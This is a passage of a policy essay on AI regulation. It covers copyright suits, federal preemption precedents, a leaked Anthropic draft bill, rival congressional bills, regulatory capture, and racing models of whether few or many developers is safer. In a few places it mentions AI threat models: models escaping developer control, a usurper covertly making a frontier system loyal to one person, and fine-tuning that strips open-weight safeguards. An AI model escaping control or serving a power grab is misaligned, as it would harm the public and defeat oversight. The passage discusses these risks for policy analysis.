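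If a developer lost, the effect on researchers would depend on the court's reasoning. If Stein adopted Chhabria's reasoning about market dilution, a library could answer that its research index doesn't flood the market with competing books. If he held that a machine's analysis of a text isn't a transformative use, the library would have a much weaker defense. The Copyright Alliance says Google's book-scanning project, which an appeals court approved in 2015, differs from AI training. But it also argues that a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's art significantly weakened the older rulings that AI developers rely on, and researchers rely on some of the same rulings.

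### How creators answer

Creators reply that free training data also benefits the largest companies. The newsletter Disconnect described how Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group that represented Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, campaigned in 2024 to keep unlicensed training legal. The newsletter argued that activists who had once opposed the film and music industries were now defending some of the world's most exploitative companies. The creators are partly right, because using free data takes computing power, and the companies with the most of it profit the most. But startups can use free data too, and the gap between them and the largest companies would probably widen if both had to pay for it.

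Creators also deny that licensing is impractical. The authors' complaint against Anthropic, excerpted in *Anthropic sued for copying books to train Claude*, cites agreements with Axel Springer, News Corp and the Associated Press, and a collective license from the Copyright Clearance Center. With a collective license, a developer signs one contract for many owners' works, which removes most of the cost of finding them. Creators add that a company that needs other people's work to make its product is responsible for getting permission, however difficult that is, and that no other industry gets its materials free just because it would otherwise have to deal with many suppliers.

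The best answer from the suits' supporters is that a license needn't cost every developer the same. If each developer paid 1 percent of its revenue, a startup with $10 million in revenue would pay $100,000, and a company with $10 billion would pay $100 million. A law could also exempt the smallest developers and nonprofit researchers. Congress did something similar in 1976, after the Supreme Court had ruled that early cable companies could carry broadcasters' programs without paying. It created a compulsory license, based the fees on each cable system's receipts, and charged the smallest systems very little.

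A compulsory license of this kind would remove most of the advantage that licensing might give incumbents, but it would also take away creators' right to refuse, which many of them care about more than the money. The payments would be small. If the company with $10 billion in revenue had used Google's 40 million books and nothing else, its $100 million would come to $2.50 a book. Legislators would also have to decide what an open-weight developer owes when it earns nothing from a model that other people use.

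A lawsuit can't easily produce a licensing system with fees based on company size. A judge can decide that a developer infringed copyright and award damages, but setting fees for a whole industry is a job for Congress or for a collective organization that most copyright owners have joined. Google and a group of authors and publishers tried to create a licensing system for books through a settlement in 2008. The settlement would have let Google sell scanned books whose copyright owners nobody could find. A federal judge rejected it in 2011, partly because it would have given Google a large advantage over competitors that hadn't copied books without permission.

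The critics are right about licensing through private deals, though a better system is possible, as the creators argue. If courts require licenses before Congress or a collective organization has set fair terms, developers will have to negotiate privately, which would favor the richest. Funders of these suits should therefore support a size-based license from the start.

### Have the suits slowed AI development or made it safer?

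Copyright suits don't seem to have slowed AI development much. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight more AI copyright suits filed that month, but no US court appears to have ordered a leading developer to stop training or withdraw a model. Even Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was small compared with how fast the industry's spending grows. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing and triples that amount every year, giving up $1.5 billion would make it reach any given level of spending about eight weeks later. Anthropic's real delay was probably shorter, because it could raise more money from investors and pay the settlement in installments, and its competitors weren't delayed at all.

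A loss for OpenAI could have a much larger effect. The publishers suing it claim rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo. At the legal minimum of $750 each, OpenAI would owe $8.1 billion, and at the rate Anthropic paid, about $32 billion. The number of payments might be far lower, since courts can treat a collection, such as one day's newspaper, as a single work. An order to destroy models would be more disruptive than paying any of these sums, but a judge would probably hesitate to impose one on a product that hundreds of millions of people use. Appeals would also take years.

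An effect on safety is even harder to find. The Anthropic settlement changed how the company may acquire books, but not how it tests its models, protects them from theft or decides when to release them. A model trained on purchased books can be just as dangerous as one trained on stolen copies.

The suits may have made developers more secretive. Meta's paper on its first Llama model, from early 2023, named Books3 as a source. By that summer, authors had started suing AI companies, and Meta's Llama 2 paper described its data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. Competition could also explain the change, but a developer that lists its sources gives plaintiffs evidence. Laws such as AB 2013 call for that kind of list, so people who support both these laws and the suits should expect the suits to make developers resist disclosure more.

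## What do companies gain when a federal safety law overrides other law?

A developer that dislikes a state's disclosure law can challenge it in court, as xAI has done, or ask Congress to preempt it, meaning override it with federal law. Preemption can displace state statutes and sometimes also the claims for damages that injured people bring under state law.

A federal safety law can set a floor, which lets states be stricter, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states make employers pay more. Companies usually prefer ceilings, partly because one set of rules is cheaper to follow than fifty. For the largest companies the paperwork probably matters less than the number of governments that can surprise them. Suppose that ten states each have a 10 percent chance this year of passing a requirement that a company would find very expensive, and that they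 decide independently. The chance that at least one of them passes it is

1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65,

or 65 percent. If only Congress may act, and its chance is also 10 percent, the company's risk falls from 65 percent to 10. States copy one another, so the real gap is smaller, but a company that sells one product nationwide may have to build it for the strictest state. The same arithmetic is the best argument for a ceiling, because with fifty legislatures at work, one of them will eventually pass a foolish rule.

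The federal laws that required cigarette warnings also protected manufacturers from some state restrictions and lawsuits. Congress required a health warning on every pack in 1965, and in a 1969 act it forbade states to restrict the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes for health reasons. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that this clause also stopped smokers from arguing in court that later advertisements should have carried stronger warnings. In *Lorillard*, the Court held that the clause overrode Massachusetts's limits on outdoor cigarette advertising, so its First Amendment ruling on outdoor advertising concerned only cigars and smokeless tobacco. Congress gave the states back part of their power over cigarette advertising in 2009.

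### Medical devices before and after 1976

In 1971 A.H. Robins began selling the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that a doctor placed in the uterus. About two million American women used it. Many developed serious infections, and several died. Robins didn't need anyone's approval to sell it, because the FDA reviewed drugs before sale but not devices. California had begun requiring its own approval for some devices.

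Congress gave the FDA that authority in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices by risk. An elastic bandage only has to meet general rules, while a heart valve needs premarket approval, which requires its maker to give the FDA reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. But Congress let devices already on sale stay on the market until the FDA demanded that proof, and it allowed new devices after a much lighter review if they were "substantially equivalent" to old ones. Congress used the same phrase in the 2009 tobacco law.

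The amendments also contained a preemption clause, which barred states from setting device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. The clause didn't mention lawsuits, and the Supreme Court needed two cases to decide how far it blocked them.

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, apparently because of a defective wire, and she needed emergency surgery. Medtronic had put the wire on sale after the lighter review, which took the FDA about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), all nine justices let her sue over the design. The FDA had found only that the wire resembled an older one. It had never required a particular design, so a jury's verdict couldn't contradict a federal requirement. Five of the nine also let her sue over how Medtronic had made and labeled the wire, because the federal rules on manufacturing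 and labeling were general and covered almost every device.

Lohr won, but five justices thought a damages award can count as a state "requirement", because a company that has to pay damages over a design will change it. The Court decided the next case on that basis.

In 1996 a doctor was trying to open Charles Riegel's blocked artery when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst. The doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure stated on its label. Riegel survived after life support and bypass surgery. The FDA had given this catheter full premarket approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), eight justices held that Riegel and his wife couldn't claim damages for its design or labeling. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion asked two questions:

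1. Had the federal government set requirements for this particular device? It had, because a manufacturer must build an approved device almost exactly as its application describes, and needs permission for changes that affect safety.
2. Would the lawsuit add a different safety requirement? It would, because a jury that found the catheter badly designed would in effect be telling Medtronic to depart from what the FDA had approved.

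Scalia added that a jury sees the patient a device has hurt but not the patients it has helped, so it may judge risk less well than the FDA does. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, replied that Congress had passed the amendments to protect patients, when women were already suing Robins, and that nobody in Congress had suggested ending such suits. She thought the clause was meant for state approval systems like California's. Justice John Paul Stevens largely agreed with her about the history but voted with the majority because he thought the clause's wording covered lawsuits, whatever Congress had intended. His vote illustrates precedent risk, since a judge can accept that legislators never wanted a safety law to have a certain result and still conclude that its text requires it.

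Patients can still sue if a company broke the FDA's own rules, since state law then requires nothing beyond those rules. This exception is narrow because a patient often can't find out what went wrong in a factory before a lawsuit begins, and because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that patients can't sue a manufacturer for deceiving the FDA.

### Wording or depth of review?

The two Medtronic cases involved the same company and the same clause, so their outcomes differed mainly because the FDA had examined one product more closely than the other. In practice, the protection can extend further than the review, although tying the two together seems sensible. Medtronic stopped selling the Sprint Fidelis, a wire for implanted defibrillators, in 2007 because it tended to fracture. The FDA had approved the wire as a change to an earlier device, which usually takes less evidence than a new application.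 A federal judge relied on *Riegel* to dismiss patients' suits over the wire in 2009, and an appeals court agreed the next year. Medtronic still settled for about $268 million, so some patients received compensation.

Whether a company is protected from lawsuits depends heavily on the statute's wording, not just on how thoroughly the government reviews its product. The FDA reviews new drugs at least as thoroughly as new devices, but Congress never wrote a preemption clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a year after *Riegel*, the Court let a musician keep the damages she had won after losing an arm to an injected anti-nausea drug, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label.

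Overall, the 1976 law probably didn't backfire. Approval must have kept some dangerous devices off the market, and full review might have caught the Dalkon Shield's problems before two million women used it. But the women it injured could sue, and Robins, which went bankrupt in 1985, funded a trust of nearly $2.5 billion for them. If the FDA had approved the Shield under the 1976 law and missed the danger, *Riegel* would have blocked most of those claims, and the women would have had no compensation fund like the one for vaccine injuries. Bills to reverse *Riegel* failed in 2008 and 2009.

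The effect on competition is less clear. A startup with an approved device gets the same protection as Medtronic, but it must first be able to afford approval. If it uses the cheaper route, it can be sued over its designs, as Medtronic was in *Lohr*.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that emphasize transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A federal ceiling would replace much of this state law. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

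According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft bill would let the government block a model's release or use only when the risk meets three conditions. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent. It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. And it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

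The Commerce Department could stop a developer only by going to a federal judge and proving its case there, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public.

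Independent evaluators would examine developers' models and practices. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

The federal law would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It would leave laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

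The figures of $1 billion and 50 people come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the catastrophic risks that a developer must plan for. Because the figures are high, a company can leave smaller dangers out of its plan. In Anthropic's draft, the same figures would limit when the government can stop a model, so officials could do nothing under the bill about a model likely to kill 40 people. Drafters often borrow numbers from earlier statutes because legislators have already accepted them, but California's legislators accepted these figures as part of a disclosure law.

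### Would it make a dangerous model harder to stop?

Hashim says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode claims more specifically that courts would find it harder to restrict a frontier model, because the draft would stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending one on catastrophic-risk grounds. He also objects that the draft requires the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but doesn't mention the harm of leaving it on sale.

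Suppose that blocking a model for a month would cost its developer and users $2 billion, and that leaving it available carries a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $5 billion, so a judge who compared expected losses would block the model. A judge told to consider the certain $2 billion, but not told how to treat an unlikely disaster, might refuse. Calvin's objection is somewhat overstated, since the government's whole petition would be about the danger and no judge could ignore it. But instructions like these matter in close cases, and a 1 percent chance might not count as "imminent".

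Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied over the weekend after the leak. His statement appears at length in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). Cimino said that a power to halt models needs a guard against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the draft wouldn't replace the government's other national security powers or its export controls, and wouldn't remove developers' liability under state common law. He defended the thresholds as the ones California uses, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them.

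Export controls are the main point in dispute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to take two of Anthropic's models off the market without going to court. If that power would survive the bill, as Cimino says, the federal government could still act as quickly as it did then. But the draft also says that nobody else may suspend a model, and the June order, though formally an export restriction, had the effect of a suspension. A developer facing a similar order could argue that the new law had replaced the power behind it. The critics are right about state courts, but their claim about federal power depends on a sentence that Anthropic could easily clarify.

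After the June order, Anthropic had reason to want some limit on that power, whatever its commercial motives. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy and is among the draft's harshest critics, also takes the danger of abuse seriously, but he wants officials to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards. Cimino had compared the blocking procedure to urgent action on workplace hazards, but Mowshowitz points out that workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without notifying the employer. A bill with the same provision could let the government stop a release for a few days while a judge heard both sides, which would answer much of the criticism.

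### A ceiling without a standard

The evaluators may be a bigger weakness than the court procedure. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Dean Ball's private certifiers might do the same, but they would at least need a license. Bad audits would also weaken the court procedure, because the Commerce Department would often depend on an evaluator the developer chose to tell it what a model can do.

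The Commerce Department also couldn't set standards for evaluators or decide what makes a model safe enough. With the state laws gone, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent AI audits, told Hashim that a bill that overrides many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve.

Cimino cited nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as areas where federal law already overrides state law. States can't regulate radiation hazards at nuclear plants, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the family of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium, could seek punitive damages under state law. By contrast, patients lose most of their claims over approved medical devices. If Anthropic's draft leaves state liability alone, as Cimino says, it is closer to the nuclear model, and courts could still make a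 careless developer pay after an accident.

In nuclear power and medical devices, however, states give way to a federal agency that sets detailed requirements. The state-law claims in *Lohr* survived because the FDA hadn't set any such requirements for the pacemaker wire's design. Anthropic's draft would displace state rules even though no federal agency would have decided what a safe model is. It would protect developers from state regulators roughly as *Riegel* protected Medtronic, in return for a review that might be no more thorough than the one in *Lohr*.

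Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, the main frontier AI bill then before Congress, in its rules on developers' security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that do AI research. These rules would add to what states now require, so the draft wouldn't simply weaken the law.

Anthropic promised to revise the preemption language, which Cimino called "not precise enough". He said the company wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on December 7 that some congressional offices had asked for the text. He also said that he hadn't read it and that his team had gone beyond its intended task.

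### The bills before Congress

Six months earlier, a ceiling on state AI rules had looked like a normal part of any federal AI bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on July 23, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its cosponsors. Its summary described uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would combine a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws.

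By early December, the leading proposals would no longer override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three such proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with Anthropic's draft and the original FRONTIER Act.

| Text | Approval and blocking | Liability | State law | Position in early December 2026 |
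|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, original | Outside audits by licensed evaluators; no approval needed | No new rule reported | Overrides state frontier AI laws | Introduced in the House in July |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluation; Commerce must persuade a court to block a model | State common law stays, according to Anthropic | Overrides state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Never introduced; company promised to revise it |
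| FRONTIER Act, revised | Outside evaluation; government can block a model; no binding safety standards | No new rule reported | Floor | Trahan's version, without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release, with outside evaluation | No new rule reported | Floor | Introduced in the Senate in December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside companies; binding standards; Commerce can block release | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Floor | Discussion draft |

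Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would turn the government's informal approvals of 2026 into a formal licensing system, with the risks that licensing poses to newcomers. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a formal Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

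None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

They may then also have to bargain over state law again. Cimino said that some members are reluctant to pass a bill that limits neither state nor federal regulation, so safety advocates can offer such a limit in exchange for votes. Obernolte's absence from the revised FRONTIER Act is consistent with this, although Trahan says she is still talking to him and he may have other reasons. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act suggests that at least some Republicans don't need that concession.

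A ceiling is riskier if it takes effect before the federal rules that are meant to replace state law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models. Because the act sets a floor, state laws would still apply in the meantime. If legislators later added a ceiling that applied immediately, neither state nor federal rules would cover much of what developers do during those 18 months. A clause that kept each state rule in force until its federal replacement took effect would prevent this, and a developer that sincerely wanted one strong national standard would have little reason to oppose it.

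### How companies influence the text

Amodei's account raises the question of why a congressional office would ask a developer to write the law that governs it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, offers some evidence. In early 2024 they held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

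| Channel | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider, for example by framing AI as a race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying through private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers or supplying the computing they need | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about models, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
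| Status | Officials' deference to famous executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence on officials and the public through the press | 7 |

Fewer mentioned money. Four named donations and gifts as an important channel in early 2024, long before the spending of the 2026 midterms.

Most of the experts worried that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. This supports Carpenter and Moss's view that modern capture mostly loosens rules. Their view also fits Anthropic's draft better than Stigler's theory does, because the state laws that the draft would override apply mainly to the largest developers. Removing them would reduce these developers' duties but wouldn't keep anyone else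 out.

These counts show which channels a small group of experts thought important, not how much each channel changed a law. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. Most of the experts didn't think American AI policy had been captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against calling it captured while the debate continues.

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf is more worried, and argues in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) that AI safety regulation runs a serious risk of capture, given what is known about capture in general. This is plausible, because regulators will depend on a few rich companies for much of their expertise. But legislators can't work out which clause to reject from a general risk of capture, and the risk also applies to a decision not to regulate, since companies lobby for that too.

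The leaked draft involved at least two of the channels in the table. Anthropic spoke to congressional offices directly, and it influenced which options they would start from by supplying statutory language. Neither is improper, and Wei and colleagues accept that legislators need technical advice from industry. One former congressional staffer told them that companies like to argue over technical details because they know more about them than anyone in government. Such an argument is particularly easy to win over a preemption clause, because most people following an AI safety bill will look at the thresholds and penalties and leave the override of state law to the lawyers.

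Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, funded independently of industry. An office with its own experts could still ask Anthropic for comments, but it wouldn't need the company to write the first draft.

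## Is it bad for safety if a few AI developers become entrenched?

Safety advocates who agree that a law would protect the largest AI developers can still disagree about whether to support it. Some may think that a few developers would race less than many and be easier to inspect, while others may be more afraid of what those few would do with their power. In 2023, Anderljung's group and Jeremy Howard both saw that licensing could centralize power, but they drew different conclusions.

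### A race in which safety costs time

The clearest argument for having fewer developers comes from a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

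A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, but considers losing the race as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The number μ measures how much skill matters. If it is large, teams usually differ in capability by more than any of them could gain by cutting safety.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

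s × e / μ = 1 / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n).

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n. If μ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. Halving the enmity, e, helps as much as halving the number of teams, n, because the formula depends on e and n only through their product.

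Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

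The risk falls sharply when skill matters more, and adding teams usually raises it. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams lowers the risk slightly, because only weak teams cut corners and the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak than the winner among two. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. That is uncomfortable for people who want developers to disclose more, although the model has no regulators or customers who could use the information.

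### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything. If finishing two months later were almost as good, a team would have much less reason to take risks. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether Western countries should merge their most advanced AI work, points out that competition can reward safety too. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to seem more responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

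Another assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. This makes a crowded field look safer than it is, because a reckless team in fifth place could also release something dangerous.

The model supports entrenchment less than it seems to. When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. Teams further back don't affect it. Extra teams raise the average risk only because they make a close second more likely. A law that kept out startups far from the frontier but left two evenly matched leaders would not make those leaders more careful.

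Two firms are enough for a dangerous race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each decide at every moment how fast to develop, from a full stop to maximum speed. They race if the hazard is low. At intermediate hazard levels, they may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety and greater patience both favor holding back.

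*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for a similar choice. Against a careful rival, a player who cuts corners earns 121.6 points if no disaster happens, while a careful player earns 59. Being careful is therefore better only if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 59/121.6, or about 51 percent. Against a rival who cuts corners, a careful player earns just 5.4 points, while one who also cuts corners earns 68 if no disaster happens, so both may keep cutting corners until the risk passes 92 percent. The researchers chose these payoffs, so the percentages aren't forecasts. But if the risk is between 51 and 92 percent, an agreement to be careful would hold once each player expected the other to keep it.

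Reducing enmity may be a better aim than reducing the number of developers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the racing model to a promise by developers to share any enormous profits. Sharing profits would make losing the race less painful without shutting anyone out. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

### Fewer developers to watch

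There are also arguments for having few developers that don't rely on reducing racing. An agency with 60 skilled testers could assign 15 to each of four developers, but only one or two to each of forty. An agreement to pause would involve six pairs of developers if there were four and 780 if there were forty, and any pair might have a dispute. Forethought adds that fewer projects would mean fewer security systems for a thief to break into and more money to protect each one, though a single large project would also attract more serious attacks.

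Some catastrophes could result from a single developer's failure, so each additional developer adds risk. Suppose each developer has an independent 1 percent chance per year of losing control of a system that could cause a catastrophe. With two developers, the chance that at least one does is about 2 percent per year. With ten, it is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10 percent. This is probably the strongest reason to want few developers at the frontier, and it holds even if they are all equally careful and none is racing.

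Having few AI developers makes problems easier to find, but inspection only helps if officials can act on the results, and that can be harder when there are very few developers. When the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026, customers could switch to other companies' models. Officials would hesitate much longer to switch off the only model that hospitals, banks and the army relied on.

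### Political influence and outside research

Entrenched companies can also use their profits to weaken the rules. *The Closing Window* (2026), about how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a report titled "One in four federal lobbyists now work on AI" by Public Citizen, the group behind the pharmacy case. Some of those lobbyists may work for schools or hospitals, so the figure doesn't measure the leading developers' influence. Having more developers wouldn't necessarily help, since they could lobby together against rules they all dislike. The greater risk is that governments come to depend on particular companies, as the states did on Philip Morris after the tobacco settlement.

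Safety research suffers if only a few companies have strong models and keep the weights private. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that some work on alignment (making models do what people intend) and interpretability (understanding how they work inside) needs direct access to a model's weights. Outsiders with the weights can also check a developer's claims independently. A company that sells access over the internet can refuse a critic or change the model during a study.

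Open weights also carry serious risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall them once they are released. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, nevertheless thinks that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative could make things worse. Most countries can't train a frontier model, and by one count only 30 have public data centers with the necessary chips. Under such restrictions, their companies would have to depend on a few foreign providers, turn to models from countries with weaker rules, or use unofficial channels.

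His best evidence is that smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using banned AI tools, but that mostly shows that people ignore office rules. Neither figure shows how much dangerous activity restricting weights would prevent.

Researchers may not need the newest weights, since the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best private ones, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Entrenchment and secrecy are also separate problems, since a large company can publish its weights and a startup can keep them private. Leading developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust suits when they cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer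 to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving this protection only to developers that regularly release capable open-weight models, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. That would keep some of the benefit of having a few leaders who can cooperate, while giving outsiders models to study.

### When everyone relies on the same model

The Singapore Consensus also credits open-weight models with reducing single points of failure. If every hospital uses one company's model, a serious fault in that model affects all of them at once, and none can take another's patients. If ten suppliers each had a tenth of the market and the same 1 percent chance of a serious fault as the single company, the average number of hospitals affected would be the same, but they would be less likely to all fail together.

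Having more AI developers reduces some dangers and increases others. Society can recover from a faulty diagnostic tool more easily if some hospitals use a different one. But having nine careful developers doesn't help if a tenth releases something that can start a pandemic. Having many suppliers also protects people less if all the suppliers build on the same open-weight model, because their products may share its faults.

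### Could a few developers take power?

A more extreme worry is that someone will use advanced AI to seize control of a country. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how readily language models help users who want to shift power, surveys recent work on this. Davidson and colleagues (2025) described how a small group might do it, and MacAskill and Assadi (2026) discussed how people with political power shape institutions to keep it.

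Past coups could fail because soldiers or officials refused to cooperate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that if important state functions were automated, a usurper would need fewer people to cooperate. People with privileged or secret access to a frontier system could also use it to persuade key decision-makers.

Forethought thinks these dangers would be greatest with a single project. No competitor would force its staff to sell their best system, so they could keep it for themselves. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to notice if someone had secretly made the system loyal to one person. For this reason, Forethought tentatively concludes that merging Western projects would probably do more harm than good, though it considers the question very uncertain.

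Four entrenched companies are much less alarming than one project. If the companies have similar abilities, each can check the others' claims and sell the public AI systems nearly as good as those any of them uses internally. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the dangers of a single dominant project, suggests that having several projects would remove quite a lot of the concern. Going from two leading developers to one is therefore probably much worse than going from ten to four.

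Market share is also a poor measure of this danger. A company with 80 percent of chatbot sales and competitors a month behind it has less opportunity to seize power than a company with few customers and a secret one-year lead. Safety laws that protect incumbents mostly affect sales. They could contribute to a dangerous lead by stopping potential competitors from raising money, but a secret breakthrough could create one much faster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably asks anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentrated power to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

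### What DuPont gained from protecting the ozone layer

A rule can enrich an incumbent and still achieve its purpose. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont, the largest producer, had over half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

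DuPont resisted regulation for years after two chemists linked CFCs to ozone loss in 1974. But by the mid-1980s, CFCs were a poor business. American consumers and regulators had turned against their use in spray cans, which left producers with too many factories and low prices. DuPont had identified possible replacements, but they would probably sell for five to ten times as much, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were freely available. A worldwide limit on CFCs would create a market for replacements that only a few large chemical companies had the money and skill to make.

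In 1986, the year after British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole, DuPont came out in favor of international limits on CFCs. The treaty that followed required a 50 percent cut. In March 1988, within days of a scientific report that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether. Two years later, governments agreed to phase them out by 2000.

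DuPont's managers said they had simply followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe think profit and the threat of stricter American rules also mattered. They call DuPont's alliance with environmentalists one of "the green and the greedy", much like Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers. Smaller producers, especially in developing countries, lost the most because they couldn't make the new chemicals. The treaty probably did entrench the large companies, at least at first.

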